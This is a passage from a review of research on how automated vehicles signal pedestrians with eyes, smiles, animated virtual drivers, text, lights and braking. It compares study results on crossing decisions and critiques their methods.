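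Participants in the 2022 experiment saw one cart on one road, and probably saw each of the four clips about ten times. With that much repetition, they could learn what the eyes meant and perhaps recognize a clip from an irrelevant background detail. A pedestrian who meets such a car for the first time has to interpret the eyes correctly without practice. Gui, Toda and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Study on Pedestrians’ Thoughts toward a Car with Gazing Eyes*, later showed physical eyes to people in a public open space who had received no explanation of them.

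The absence of danger probably affected the results too. On a real road, a wrong guess can be fatal and waiting takes only a few seconds, so most people who are unsure will wait. Participants in a headset could guess wrong without being hurt, so some of the dangerous crossings that the eyes prevented may be ones that nobody would have attempted in front of a real cart.

Pedestrians can also be more watchful in virtual reality. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) compared pedestrians' behaviour in front of a real vehicle and a virtual one. When the vehicle had no eHMI, people watched the virtual one for longer before crossing. With an eHMI, their behaviour in the two settings was more alike. People also paid significantly more attention to the virtual vehicle after they had decided to cross.

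This looks like caution, perhaps because speed and distance are harder to judge in a headset. People who look longer at the front of a vehicle are more likely to notice eyes mounted there, so laboratory results may overstate how many pedestrians would see the eyes in the street.

Asking participants for a single yes or no is another simplification, which newer virtual-reality experiments avoid. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026), participants in headsets walked across a real 10 m by 5 m room while a virtual shuttle approached from 17.3 m away at 15 km/h. At a steady speed, it would have reached them in just over four seconds. The shuttle displayed a pedestrian sign instead of eyes, but the method would work well for eyes too, because people who are already walking can slow down, look again and change their minds, and the headset's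 eye tracker records whether they looked at the display.

### Newer studies of eyes

Two studies published in 2026 tested eyes again, though neither repeated Chang's experiment. In Sejima's test of the domed eye, students rated the display with both a pupil and a silhouette above the one with only a pupil, for trust and for whether it made them think about crossing. But the test had no condition without a display, and every student walked across the mock road and back each time, so nobody had to decide whether to cross. Nine questions about three displays also allow 27 pairwise comparisons, and one or two of these would reach the 5% significance level by chance.

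In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) from Igarashi's laboratory tested a real automated vehicle with animated eyes, with a red and green light strip, and with no display. Twenty people crossed either in front of the vehicle or after it had passed. The type of display had no significant effect on when they started to cross (p = 0.52).

That null result is weaker evidence than it seems. The study mainly tested whether AI models could stand in for human participants. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, played 20 "personas" based on the real participants and responded to videos of the same vehicle. The analysis pooled the people with the personas, and it also narrowly failed to find a significant difference between a vehicle that stopped and one that drove on (p = 0.0502). A measure that barely detects whether the vehicle stopped is unlikely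 to detect the effect of a display. The clearest difference between people and personas came when the vehicle with eyes stopped, so the pooled average may hide an effect that the eyes had on the people.

The interviews are more informative. The researchers intended a gaze towards the pedestrian to mean both that the vehicle had noticed them and that it was safe to cross. Eighteen of the 20 participants took it to mean that the vehicle was aware of pedestrians. The other two thought the eyes showed which way the vehicle would drive next. None of the personas gave this second interpretation. In the researchers' summary, neither interpretation includes stopping, although the eyes had looked towards the participants only when the vehicle was going to stop.

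## Mouths and facial expressions, from car grilles to virtual drivers

Eyes on a vehicle can show that it has noticed someone without showing whether it will stop. A facial expression might make that clear, because people's faces often show whether they are willing to cooperate. Designers have therefore given cars smiling mouths and, on the windscreen, animated heads that nod or scowl. Many people already see cars as having faces, even without these additions.

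### Faces in ordinary car fronts

For *Face to Face* (2008), Windhager, Slice and colleagues showed 40 people the fronts of 38 real car models from the mid-2000s. Participants used sliders to rate each car on 19 traits related to age, sex, emotion and personality. They also said whether they saw a human face, an animal face or no face, and marked any facial features they could find. A third of them saw a face in at least 90% of the cars. Participants usually saw the headlamps as eyes and the grille or air intake as a mouth.

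The researchers then marked corresponding points on every car front, such as the corners of the headlamps, and calculated which shapes went with which ratings. Participants agreed most about how powerful a car looked. They rated wide cars with a narrow windscreen and slim headlamps set far apart as dominant and adult.

These are judgements of character, and a car that looks angry looks just as angry when it is braking or parked. Such judgements can still affect what pedestrians do. In *Putting Up a Big Front*, Klatt, Chesham and Lobmaier (2016) had people stand at a virtual zebra crossing while cars with dominant or friendly fronts approached. The researchers expected people to keep a greater distance from the dominant-looking cars and to overestimate their speed. Participants let friendly-looking cars come closer before starting to cross, but only when the cars were large. Speed estimates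 depended on size, with small cars seeming faster than large ones.

The friendly fronts contained no information about what the cars would do, yet people left themselves a smaller margin in front of the large ones. Making an automated car look pleasant all the time may therefore be risky. But the evidence is thin, because the effect appeared in only one of the two size groups. Car fronts that differ in friendliness also differ in other ways, such as headlamp height, so the face may not be the cause.

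### The Smiling Car

Semcon, a Swedish product-development company, presented its Smiling Car concept in 2016. When the car's sensors detected a pedestrian, a smile lit up on its front display to confirm that the car would stop. Karin Eklund, Semcon's head of user experience, said in HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* that the company had worked on the idea for some years, after noticing that most people in the field thought only about the car and its driver.

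Semcon also surveyed people in Sweden, Britain, the United States and Germany. According to Popular Science's *People Want to Interact*, 80% said they seek eye contact with the driver before crossing at an intersection, and nearly half had very little trust in autonomous vehicles. AlAdawy's photographs suggest that they would often fail to see the driver's eyes. The survey supports eyes more than a mouth, because people who look for eye contact want to know whether the driver has seen them. Semcon's smile was meant to show both that the car had seen the pedestrian and that it would stop. The eyes on the Tokyo golf cart later combined the same two messages.

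*Ghost on the Windshield* describes two steps by which a pedestrian gets from a smile to "this car will stop". The pedestrian first connects the smile with friendliness or kindness, and then connects friendliness with giving way, because the pedestrian and the car need the same piece of road. Both steps can fail. A driver may smile at a child on the pavement and carry on driving, a manufacturer may leave a smile on all day because it likes the look, and a car may smile because it is stopping for somebody else.

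The display also needs an expression for when the car is *not* going to stop, and a smile has no obvious opposite. Several designs use a neutral face, but a pedestrian could see the same face if the car had failed to detect her or the display had frozen. She would probably wait in all of these cases, which is safe, but she wouldn't know whether the car had seen her.

A sad face is a clearer visual opposite to a happy face, but it is a worse signal. In 2020, Chang tested a green happy face for yielding and a red sad face for not yielding. Rouchitsas and Alm object that a driver has no reason to be saddened by a pedestrian, and that a sad expression tends to draw people closer because it signals a need for help or comfort. The colours also make Chang's test hard to interpret, since a pedestrian could ignore the expression and treat the display as a traffic light. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon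 (2026), in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, advise against red and green on vehicles because road users already associate those colours with other meanings.

People can see a mouth on the grille from more places than they can see a face on the windscreen. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon simulated which parts of an SUV are visible to people in various positions. In four of their scenarios, a pedestrian on the pavement watches a vehicle that is approaching or pulling out. The grille was readily visible in three of these and the windscreen in two. When the vehicle came out of an alley across the pedestrian's own pavement, neither was readily visible. The front doors and wings, where nobody puts a mouth, were readily visible in that scenario.

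### An animated driver on the windscreen

By 2022, most experiments with smiles, closed eyes and waving hands on cars had produced discouraging results. Rouchitsas and Alm suggest two reasons. The faces were crude drawings that looked nothing like real expressions, and most were on the bonnet, grille or roof, while pedestrians would look for a driver behind the windscreen. Placement can't be the whole explanation, because two of the disappointing studies did not have that problem.

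Their remedy is a virtual human character. Furuya and colleagues had already put a full-sized one in the driver's seat, where it either made eye contact with the pedestrian or looked along the road. Eye contact didn't change how efficiently people crossed or how safe they felt, but the vast majority preferred the character that looked at them. Some participants suggested adding gestures.

Rouchitsas and Alm added facial expressions. Their character looks at a pedestrian to show that the car has detected them, and its expression or head movement shows what the car will do. A smile or a nod means that the car is yielding, while an angry face, a surprised face or a shake of the head means that it is not. For ordinary driving, which they call cruising, they tried a neutral face and a "cheek puff", in which the character repeatedly inflates and deflates its cheeks. The cheek puff is supposed to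 be meaningless, and is there only to show people that the face is a working display rather than a picture stuck on the glass.

Before the main experiment, the researchers checked that people could recognize the expressions. Fifteen participants chose from 14 descriptions, such as "Looking to my right while smiling". After the researchers excluded one person with low accuracy, the rest identified the smile 99.6% of the time and the nod 97.5%.

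Thirty other people, 23 of them with a background in engineering, then took part in the main experiment. Each stood 80 cm from a monitor and watched a male or female character that looked either straight at them or 8° to one side and made one of the seven expressions. Everyone saw each of the 28 combinations ten times. After each clip, they imagined that an automated car was approaching from the right on a one-way street and chose "Cross" or "Not cross". They had no time limit and could replay the clip. The researchers had told them that the character would show whether the car had detected them and what it intended to do, but not what any expression meant.

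The researchers reported accuracy, counting "Not cross" as the right answer for five of the expressions and "Cross" for the other two. Converting their figures into the share of trials on which people chose to cross makes the expressions easier to compare:

| Expression | Intended meaning | Chose to cross, character looking at them | Chose to cross, character looking aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head shake | Not yielding | 0.3% | 0.2% |
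| Surprised face | Not yielding | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Angry face | Not yielding | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Cheek puff | Cruising | 13.2% | 13.3% |
| Neutral face | Cruising | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Smile | Yielding | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| Nod | Yielding | 96.3% | 93.7% |

People crossed on about 18% of trials with the neutral face, which roughly shows what they do without a signal. Compared with that, the smile conveyed a lot, but the nod conveyed significantly more (p = 0.008). Rouchitsas and Alm had decided in advance that an expression was effective if people responded correctly at least 85% of the time, and the smile clearly fell short of that.

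The published statistics suggest that the smile averaged about 75% because about a quarter of the participants hardly ever crossed for one, not because everyone hesitated over a quarter of the smiles. The test result implies that the difference between a person's scores for the nod and the smile had a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points. If all 30 people had responded to each expression with the same probability, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 8 points. It would be near 39 if, for example, six people nearly always crossed for a nod and nearly always refused for a smile, while the other 24 treated the two alike.

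So the smile probably had a clear meaning for most participants and a different one for a minority. This is harder to fix than a faint signal, because a bigger or brighter smile would not help someone who sees it clearly but takes it for mere politeness. Rouchitsas and Alm similarly suggest that a person in a negotiation can smile kindly and still refuse, whereas a nod usually means that the two sides have agreed. The researchers did not interview participants afterwards, so nobody knows what the smile meant to those who stayed on the pavement.

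The result also counts against the idea that earlier smiles failed because they were badly drawn. These characters had raised cheeks and parted lips, and people recognized the smile almost every time, but its meaning was still ambiguous.

People who misread the smile in this experiment would only have lost time waiting for a car that was going to stop. But people chose to cross on three quarters of the trials with a smile, so a car that smiled to look friendly while driving on could lead many of them into its path.

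The expressions for "not yielding" scored almost perfectly, but a high score was easier to get on them. Someone who learned nothing from the display and cautiously chose "Not cross" every time would have scored 100% on all five expressions that did not mean yielding. The head shake scored 99.7%, but it led to about 17 fewer crossings per 100 trials than the neutral face, which is a useful improvement but much smaller than the score suggests.

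The case for the cheek puff is weaker still. The researchers recommend it because it reached 86.8%, above the 85% mark, while the neutral face reached only 82.3%. But the difference was far from significant (p = 0.594). The spread of the results also implies that some people crossed more readily for the neutral face and others for the puffed cheeks, as you would expect if they were guessing what the faces meant.

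Rouchitsas and Alm justify the angry face partly by pointing out that drivers often get angry when a jaywalking pedestrian forces them to brake. But a driver who is angry for that reason is already braking, so a pedestrian could reasonably conclude that the car will stop. Few participants did so here, and the statistics are consistent with a single participant crossing for the angry face on nearly every trial. On a street, a car with this display would also have to show an angry face to people who had done nothing wrong, simply because it had priority. The questionnaire that Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon propose for rating displays includes questions about upsetting imagery, which would apply to an angry face coming towards a child. The head shake worked at least as well without seeming hostile.

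Gaze, the half of the design devoted to awareness, had no significant effect on any of these decisions. Rouchitsas and Alm regard this as a strength, because two people standing side by side could both use an expression aimed at one of them. The task didn't require participants to look at the eyes, and nobody asked them whether they thought the car had detected them.

Participants also didn't have to find the face on a moving car. On the monitor, the male character's head was 31.5 cm tall and filled about 22° of the participant's view. A head of the same size on a windscreen 20 m away would cover less than 1°. The nod was also small, tipping the head by only 4°. A point on the face 15 cm from the axis of rotation would move about 1 cm, which is 1.8 arcminutes at 20 m and 1.2 at 30 m, close to the limit of normal eyesight. Designers could exaggerate the nod, but they would then have to test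 whether people still recognised it as one. Rouchitsas and Alm acknowledge that distance, speed, rain and poor light would probably make the face harder to read, but add that the car's movement might help people interpret it.

### Smiles and nods against the clock

The advantage of the nod depends on what researchers measure. In *Smiles and Angry Faces vs. Nods and Head Shakes*, Rouchitsas and Alm (2023) tested how fast people could respond to four of the seven expressions. The same two characters smiled, nodded, looked angry or shook their heads, always looking straight at the participant. This time they explained beforehand what the expressions meant, told participants to respond as fast and accurately as possible, and set a tight time limit. Participants responded faster to the smile and the angry face than to the nod and the head shake.

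The movements may explain much of this. In the 2022 clips, the character nodded twice in just over 1.1 seconds, or nearly 0.6 seconds per nod. A smile is visible as soon as the corners of the mouth start to rise and is recognizable in any single frame, while a still picture of a nod shows only a slightly tilted head. If the later clips had similar timing, people had to wait longer for the nod to become clear. At 30 km/h, a car covers almost 5 m in the time of one nod. A pedestrian who glances up halfway through could miss the nod but would still see a held smile.

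People therefore did better with a nod in the experiment where they had to work out the meaning for themselves, and were quicker with a smile in the one where they already knew the code. A city that could teach everyone the code might prefer the smile, but its resemblance to a human smile would then matter less, because people can also learn what a lamp means. De Clercq and colleagues, whose work Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon summarize, found that text was the kind of display that needed no training, which is the advantage usually claimed for faces.

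The difference in procedure was deliberate. Rouchitsas (2025), in *A Framework for Disentangling Efficiency from Effectiveness in External HMI Evaluation Procedures*, argues that researchers should never test understanding and speed together. If they explain a display beforehand, a correct answer no longer shows that people understood it unaided. If they hurry participants, a wrong answer might come from either haste or confusion. On this view, tests of understanding need unexplained displays and unlimited time, while tests of speed need explained displays and limited time.

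That is good advice for finding out why a display fails, but it is less useful for finding out whether it fails on a street, where nobody has explained the face and the car keeps getting closer. A pedestrian who takes four seconds to work out that a nod means "go ahead" has understood it too late, and a quick response from someone who was told that morning what the smile means doesn't show how a typical pedestrian would respond. Neither experiment tested people who had to interpret an unexplained face under time pressure. Rouchitsas accepts that the trade-off between understanding and speed needs more research, and that improving one could make the other worse.

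### When a face is almost human

Making faces more lifelike could make people like them less. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like machines more as the machines look more human, until a close but imperfect resemblance suddenly makes them eerie. Mori called this drop in liking the uncanny valley and expected movement to deepen it. Later experiments have given mixed support, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure human likeness and eeriness. The idea is still relevant to a head on a windscreen, which needs to look enough like a driver for people to recognize its expressions and has to move to show them.

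The characters in *Ghost on the Windshield* were not very lifelike. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants in the preliminary test gave them average scores of 1.6 for realism, 2.0 for naturalness, 1.9 for friendliness, 1.2 for attractiveness and 0.9, or about "slightly", for threateningness. The researchers didn't ask about eeriness, so it's unclear from these ratings whether the characters fell into the uncanny valley. But the ratings do show that people can identify an expression almost perfectly on a face they find only slightly to moderately realistic.

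That weakens the case for more realism. Testing whether realism helps would require showing the same nod on a cartoon, on a character like these and on a near-photographic head, and measuring both crossing decisions and discomfort. A pedestrian may find a nodding head on an empty car deeply unpleasant and still know that the car will stop. But an eerie face can hold people's attention when they should be watching the traffic. Rouchitsas and Alm themselves suggest that a virtual character might distract curious or astonished bystanders.

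### Emotional eyes in shared spaces

In shared spaces such as campus paths and plazas, vehicles move slowly among pedestrians, usually with no signals to show who goes first. Designers who work on these spaces often want people to like having the vehicle around as well as understand it. In *My Eyes Speak* (2023), Wang, Wijenayake and colleagues tried to improve an automated vehicle's "perceived sociability" by giving it robotic eyes that express emotions, and they reported that people found it more sociable.

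People could rate a vehicle as highly sociable and still predict its actions no better than chance. A sociability rating reflects what they think it would be like to share a space with the vehicle, so they could give happy eyes the same high score whether the vehicle stops or drives past. To measure whether people understand the vehicle's intent, researchers have to ask them what it will do next, before it does it, and compare their answers with what happens.

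Emotions are especially likely to produce this gap because the same emotion can be a reaction to opposite events. Happy eyes might mean that the vehicle is letting a pedestrian pass, or that the pedestrian has just let the vehicle pass. Someone deciding whether to step forward would need to go in the first case and wait in the second. Sad eyes could signal that the vehicle is stuck and needs people to make way. But if sad expressions draw people closer, as Rouchitsas and Alm argue, they might lead someone to approach a vehicle that is about to move.

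The idea of emotional vehicles comes largely from smaller machines. In *How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians?*, Wang, Hespanhol and Tomitsch (2021) looked for lessons in research on emotionally expressive non-humanoid robots, such as household companions and drones. Misreading a companion robot's mood does little harm, but a two-tonne shuttle can injure someone even at walking pace, so people need to misread it much less often.

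More recent work has begun to examine the traffic situation along with the emotion. In 2024, Yu, Tran and Tomitsch studied the effects of an automated vehicle that expressed emotions towards pedestrians in four road-sharing scenarios. Emotional expressions were already known to improve people's experience of robots, but they noted that little research had examined whether such expressions could support encounters on the road. Varying the scenario matters because pedestrians need to know what has just happened between them and the vehicle to interpret its happy or annoyed expression.

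This suggests a more modest use for emotional expressions, after it is settled who goes first. If a woman waits and the vehicle passes, happy eyes can serve as thanks without signaling what the vehicle will do next, and she has no reason to act on them. The remaining risk is that the next person along the path, who didn't see her wait, could take the same eyes as an invitation to step out.

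## Faces compared with text, lights and the vehicle's movement

Most tests of eyes and smiles compared a face with another face or with a car that had no display. A car maker could instead put a word or a lamp on the front of the car, or program the car to brake earlier. A few experiments have compared faces with such alternatives in the same task, and people usually found a word or a traffic symbol clearer than a face.

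### A smile, a word and two kinds of light

De Clercq and colleagues (2019) put 28 people (average age 25) at the kerb of a virtual street. Cars approached at 50 km/h, and about one in seven or eight braked from 35 m away and stopped 7.5 m short of the participant. Some cars had no display. The others had a smile modelled on Semcon's Smiling Car, the word WALK, a bar of light that swept across the front, or a "front brake light" that changed from green to pale cyan. Participants held down a button while they felt safe to cross.

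When a car stopped for them, participants felt safe 65.3% of the time without a display and about 75% of the time with one. The measurement covered 8.4 seconds, from when the car was 50 m away until it drove off again. Afterwards, participants looked at a picture of each display in both states, said whether they would feel safe to cross, and ranked the displays by preference.

| Display | Time people felt safe in front of a yielding car | Would feel safe, from a picture of the "yielding" state | Would feel safe, from a picture of the "not yielding" state | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
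|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALK | 76.2% | 27 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 2.89 |
| Smile | 74.8% | 22 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 2.25 |
| Sweeping light bar | 74.4% | 17 of 28 | 4 of 28 | 2.46 |
| Front brake light | 74.0% | 18 of 28 | 7 of 28 | 2.79 |

People liked the smile best and found it the second clearest display after text. But the four displays did not differ significantly in how long people felt safe, and the difference between WALK and the smile was about 0.1 seconds. Timing mattered far more. The displays changed state when the car was 50, 35 or 20 m away, and people felt safe 79.3% of the time with the earliest change and 69.5% with the latest, a difference of 0.8 seconds. A smile shown at 50 m would probably help more than a word shown at 20 m.

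The averages don't show how much participants had to learn over nine consecutive rounds with each display. In the first round, they felt safe for significantly longer with WALK than with any other display. Scores for the smile and both kinds of light rose significantly by the ninth round, while scores for WALK started high and barely changed. These participants needed practice with the smile, which Semcon had promoted as "readily understood by everyone". A pedestrian in the street won't see it nine times in a few minutes.

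Some of the advantage of text may come from the meaning of the word used. WALK is an instruction to the pedestrian, while a smile at most describes the car's attitude. In a crowdsourced experiment with 1,438 people, egocentric messages like WALK, which refer to the pedestrian's action, were more persuasive than allocentric ones, which refer to the vehicle's. Comparing a smile with "I am stopping" would be a fairer test of faces against words.

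The smile did have one advantage over the lights, in that people who misread it mostly lost time rather than putting themselves in danger. The green lamp meant that the car was keeping its speed, but a quarter of the participants said they would feel safe to cross in front of it, presumably because they took green to mean "go". Only one person made that mistake with the face.

### A smile against traffic-light symbols

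In *Investigating the Influence of External Car Displays on Pedestrians’ Crossing Behavior*, Holländer, Colley and colleagues (2019) compared two human-like designs with symbols borrowed from pedestrian lights. One car had a smile on its grille, and another had a robot in the driver's seat that waved people across. A third showed a walking green man or a raised yellow hand, and a fourth had a blank display. The 32 participants walked around a virtual street and received no explanation of the displays. A banknote lying in the road gave them a reason to step off the kerb.

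The researchers measured how long participants took to step onto the road after first seeing the car. The green man cut this time by an estimated 1.85 seconds compared with the blank display, and the waving robot by 0.94 seconds. The smile's effect fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. On a scale from 1 to 5 for understandability, participants rated the green man 4.5, the smile 3.0, the robot 2.6 and the blank display 1.7.

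All three displays were always accurate, and nobody stepped out in front of a car that was not going to stop. When the car was going to stop, people stepped out before it had stopped in 27 of 64 trials with the green man, compared with 15 with the smile, 7 with the robot and 5 with the blank display. In these early crossings the car was on average 7 m away and still moving at 10 km/h. A clear display therefore leads people to step out sooner, which saves time as long as the display is accurate.

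The robot was at a disadvantage, because it had no gesture for "don't cross" and, as Holländer and colleagues acknowledge, may have waved too simply and too fast. The symbols also had brighter colours than the smile. Still, most participants preferred the green man, mainly because it was familiar. This is awkward for advocates of faces, who argue that people already know how to read them. Participants had known smiles for even longer than green men, but smiles aren't specifically about crossing a road.

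### Larger comparisons

Two other comparisons covered more designs in less depth. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?*, Löcken and colleagues (2019) sorted 28 designs and studies into five groups and built one concept from each group in virtual reality. They varied whether the car stopped and how early its display came on. They concluded that a good concept is highly visible, puts information on the street and uses unambiguous signals such as green lights. A face is at a disadvantage by these criteria because it is on the car rather than the street and people can disagree about what it means.

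Löcken and colleagues also found that continuously showing the pedestrian's detected position seemed unnecessary and might irritate people. This counts against eyes that follow someone across the road, as does a test with a real car. In 2020, Faas and colleagues fitted a car with lights that followed pedestrians as they crossed, in an attempt to imitate eye contact. According to the summary in *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), people took longer to cross with this display than with a steady light, and interviews suggested that it drew too much attention. A person already halfway across has little use for a signal that the car has detected them, and may slow down to look at it.

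For *Survey on eHMI concepts*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019) ran two large crowdsourced surveys. In one, people judged the clarity of 28 images, videos and patent drawings of car makers' displays, and they generally regarded text as clearest. The method gives text an advantage, because someone at a computer can read a word at leisure without having to find it on a moving car. But the result agrees with de Clercq's and with the Tokyo group's 2018 video study.

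*How should external human-machine interfaces behave?* (Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues, 2021), a later study by the same Delft group, tested colour, position, timing and message with 1,434 participants. The messages were four phrases and a light bar, with no faces.

### Clear, visible or familiar

Text works on first sight only for people who can read it. Spanish speakers find Spanish messages on a car more compelling than English ones. Text must also be large enough to read from a distance. A person with normal eyesight can just read a letter that covers 5 arcminutes, or 7 cm tall at 50 m, and comfortable reading takes letters two or three times that size. "WALK" fits across a grille in 15 cm letters, but "I am giving way to you" does not. Three of de Clercq's participants complained that the text was hard to read from far away, though this was partly due to the headset's low resolution.

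Lights don't depend on language, and people can see them from further away and from more directions than they can read a word. People have to learn the code, but this may not take long. Lau and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Avsar and colleagues in which participants understood a band of light after at most three encounters. If every car in a city used the same code, most residents would see it three times within days.

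That weakens the argument for a face, which is that people can understand it without learning. In de Clercq's experiment, people had to learn what the smile meant, and once they had, it worked about as well as a lamp whose meaning they had learned. The remaining advantages of a face are that people like it and that its neutral state misled hardly anyone.

### What braking conveys

A yielding car has to slow down, which also signals its intention without a display. *How Should an Automated Vehicle Communicate Its Intention to a Pedestrian?* tested this in virtual reality, where participants pressed a button once they understood what an approaching car would do. The car's driving alone could convey its intention, and the paper recommends that yielding cars slow down early.

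Early braking gives the pedestrian more time and keeps the car further away, but it can be hard to see. The cars in de Clercq's experiment braked at 3.5 m/s², which slows a car by almost 13 km/h in the first second. A car at 30 km/h that brakes at only 0.9 m/s² slows by about 3 km/h in the same time and ends up less than half a metre behind where it would have been, which a pedestrian 40 m away is unlikely to notice.

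Lau and colleagues review experiments that are consistent with this. In a study by Fuest and colleagues, pedestrians preferred a car that began braking 25 m away to one that began at 16 m, but they took longer to recognize the intention of the earlier-braking car. Fuest and colleagues suggest that people used the extra time to become confident, but the gentler braking may have been harder to see. Ackermann and colleagues asked people to press a button as soon as they noticed a car slowing, and they noticed sooner at 30 km/h than at 20 km/h.

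A car can make early braking obvious by exaggerating it. In a real-car experiment by Dey, Matviienko and colleagues, one version braked at more than 5 m/s² from 45 m away, which would feel like an emergency stop to a passenger, then crept towards the pedestrian before stopping. Drivers also sometimes stop well short of the line to show that they will wait. Both methods delay the people in the car or make the ride less comfortable, whereas a display does neither.

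### What a display adds to braking

Recent work on this question has mostly used lights and symbols. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, recorded the eye movements of people watching videos of an approaching car, and analysed crossing decisions from 60 participants aged 18 to 27. The car either kept going at 50 km/h or began to brake 39 m away and stopped 4 m short of the viewer. It had a visible driver, no driver, a text label saying it was automated, that label and a roof sensor, or the label, the sensor and an animated icon on the grille that showed a pedestrian when the car was yielding.

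People based their decisions mainly on the car's movement. When the car kept going, they waited for it to pass in 92% of trials. When it yielded, they mostly crossed once it had stopped or nearly stopped. Removing the driver made no practical difference to the average decision time, which went from 8.61 to 8.62 seconds. The icon cut the average to 7.52 seconds. The car stopped 8 seconds into the video, so people typically decided about half a second before it stopped when there was an icon, and about half a second after when there wasn't.

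The eye movements are relevant to where a face should go. Participants looked at the grille and bonnet more often than at the windscreen. Each look at the windscreen lasted longer when a driver sat behind it, as designers of virtual drivers would expect. But the icon on the grille drew participants' eyes, and they looked at the windscreen less with that version than with any other. The label and roof sensor also attracted attention, but neither made anyone decide faster. People could likewise look often at a face whether it informs them or only distracts them.

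The icon that meant "not yielding" raised the average clarity rating from 5.8 to 7.4 out of 9, but it did not significantly change decision times, and slightly more people crossed in front of the car. Lyu and colleagues used a flashing automated-vehicle symbol for this message, which people could easily have taken to mean that the car was automated and would keep them safe. High clarity ratings are therefore weak evidence that people have understood a display as its designers intended.

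Lau and colleagues tested a light band outdoors on a real car that participants believed was automated. The band was off, lit steadily to show that the car was driving itself, or changed to show that the car was going to yield. People started to cross earlier and felt safer with the changing light than with the steady light or no light. The steady light, which did not show whether the car would stop, did not have this effect.

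### When the display and the movement disagree

Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, used a car that drove itself, with a backup driver hidden behind the sun visor. Thirty-two people encountered it at a marked crossing in Spain. The car approached at 30 km/h and began to brake either 40 or 20 m before its stopping point. In half of the runs, a strip of lights on the bumper was red while the car cruised and turned green when it began to slow. In a first run, the car drove through without stopping, which gave participants reason to be careful.

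The light led people to enter the car's lane while the car was significantly further away, but only when the car braked early. When it braked late, people rated it more favourably with the light on, yet they entered the lane with less time to spare before the car would have reached them at its current speed. This could be a sign of false reassurance. But the published analysis contains 60 one-sided comparisons of this kind, and about three would be significant by chance if nothing had any effect.

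The results make sense if a light is most useful when the car's movement gives only a faint signal. Early braking was hard to see, and the green light drew attention to it. In the late-braking runs, the light stayed red until the car was 20 m from its stopping point, so it changed as late as the car braked. The light and the movement never contradicted each other, even in these runs. Izquierdo and colleagues called the late braking "aggressive", but at 1.7 m/s² it was softer than the braking that Dey and colleagues called gentle.

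Dey's experiment and Lau's both found that a light works best when the car's movement matches it. People in Dey's study were more willing to cross when the light came with early or gentle braking than with late, hard braking. In Lau's, people felt safer and trusted the car more when the changing light came with early yielding. People seem to discount a signal that a car will yield if the car is still approaching them fast.

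Pedestrians don't discount the display completely. In de Clercq's earliest condition, the display signalled people to cross when the car was 50 m away, but the car kept its full speed for another 15 m, or just over a second. More people pressed the button before the car slowed in this condition than when the display changed later. Someone who steps out when a car at 50 km/h is 35 m away has 2.5 seconds before it arrives, about as long as it takes to walk across one lane. If the car then failed to brake, that person would be in danger because they had relied on the display instead of the car's movement.

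De Clercq and colleagues did not test a display that wrongly indicated the car would stop, so their results don't show how many people would notice the error in time. Survey answers from another study give some reason for concern. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment in virtual reality on multi-lane streets, included a survey in which 72% of participants trusted eHMIs to improve safety, though only 38% said they understood them or had encountered one before.

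### Whether cars need displays at all

The argument that movement is enough is based on how people respond to cars with displays. Clamann, Aubert and Cummings showed 50 people a car with either a walk symbol or a readout of its speed. Neither display significantly changed how long people took to decide whether to cross. Three quarters noticed the display, but only 12% said it had influenced them. In the 2020 experiment by Faas and colleagues, people felt safer with a display but did not start to cross significantly earlier. If a car braked early enough for pedestrians to understand it, they would not have to learn a new signal, and the car would not need extra hardware that could fail.

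Surveys seem to contradict this, because people say they want displays. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 88% of participants preferred fully driverless vehicles to have an eHMI. The eHMI made the vehicle's intention easier to understand for 84% and harder for 12%. But people can prefer a display because it reassures them, even if they would have crossed just as safely without it.

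A better argument for displays is that a vehicle's movement is sometimes ambiguous. A car moving at walking pace has little speed to lose, so its braking is hard to see. A car that slows before a turn may be yielding or only taking the corner. Lau et al. and Holländer et al. both argue that displays are most useful in such encounters.

Holländer's results only partly support this. One of the two scenarios, a car turning into the participant's street, was chosen because the car's slowing was ambiguous. Displays shortened decision times by up to 25% in that scenario and by up to 35% when the car came straight along the road from behind. If ambiguous slowing were the main reason to have a display, displays should have helped more with the turning car. But the straight scenario was also difficult, because participants first saw the car when they turned to cross and had little time to watch it.

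Even a convincing case for displays at low speed would not extend to faces, because the tests that varied a real car's braking used lights. There are road studies with faces, including one at Nottingham by Large et al. (2025), who say that many eHMI concepts lack a theoretical basis or an empirical evaluation. A face is more likely to work at walking pace than at 50 km/h. But in Holländer's turning scenario, where the car slowed to about 15 km/h, people found a green man much easier to understand than the smile.

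## What people do when they meet a vehicle with a face on a real road

Researchers at Nottingham and Tokyo have driven cars with faces or eyes past pedestrians outdoors to find out how people respond when they are going about their day. The participants who compared smiles, words and green men in a headset had agreed to take part and had little to do except watch one approaching car. A student walking to a lecture, by contrast, is thinking about other things, may reach the kerb when the car is already braking, and doesn't know that it has a display.

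### Hiding the driver

The ghost driver method comes from *Ghost Driver*, a Stanford University study by Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) of how people react to an empty driver's seat. Californian law still required a human in that seat during tests of self-driving cars, so the researchers disguised the driver as the seat. They built a costume from wire mesh and papier-mâché and covered it with an ordinary seat cover, with black see-through fabric around the driver's head. The driver wore black gloves and steered from the bottom of the wheel. Fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" made the car look self-driving.

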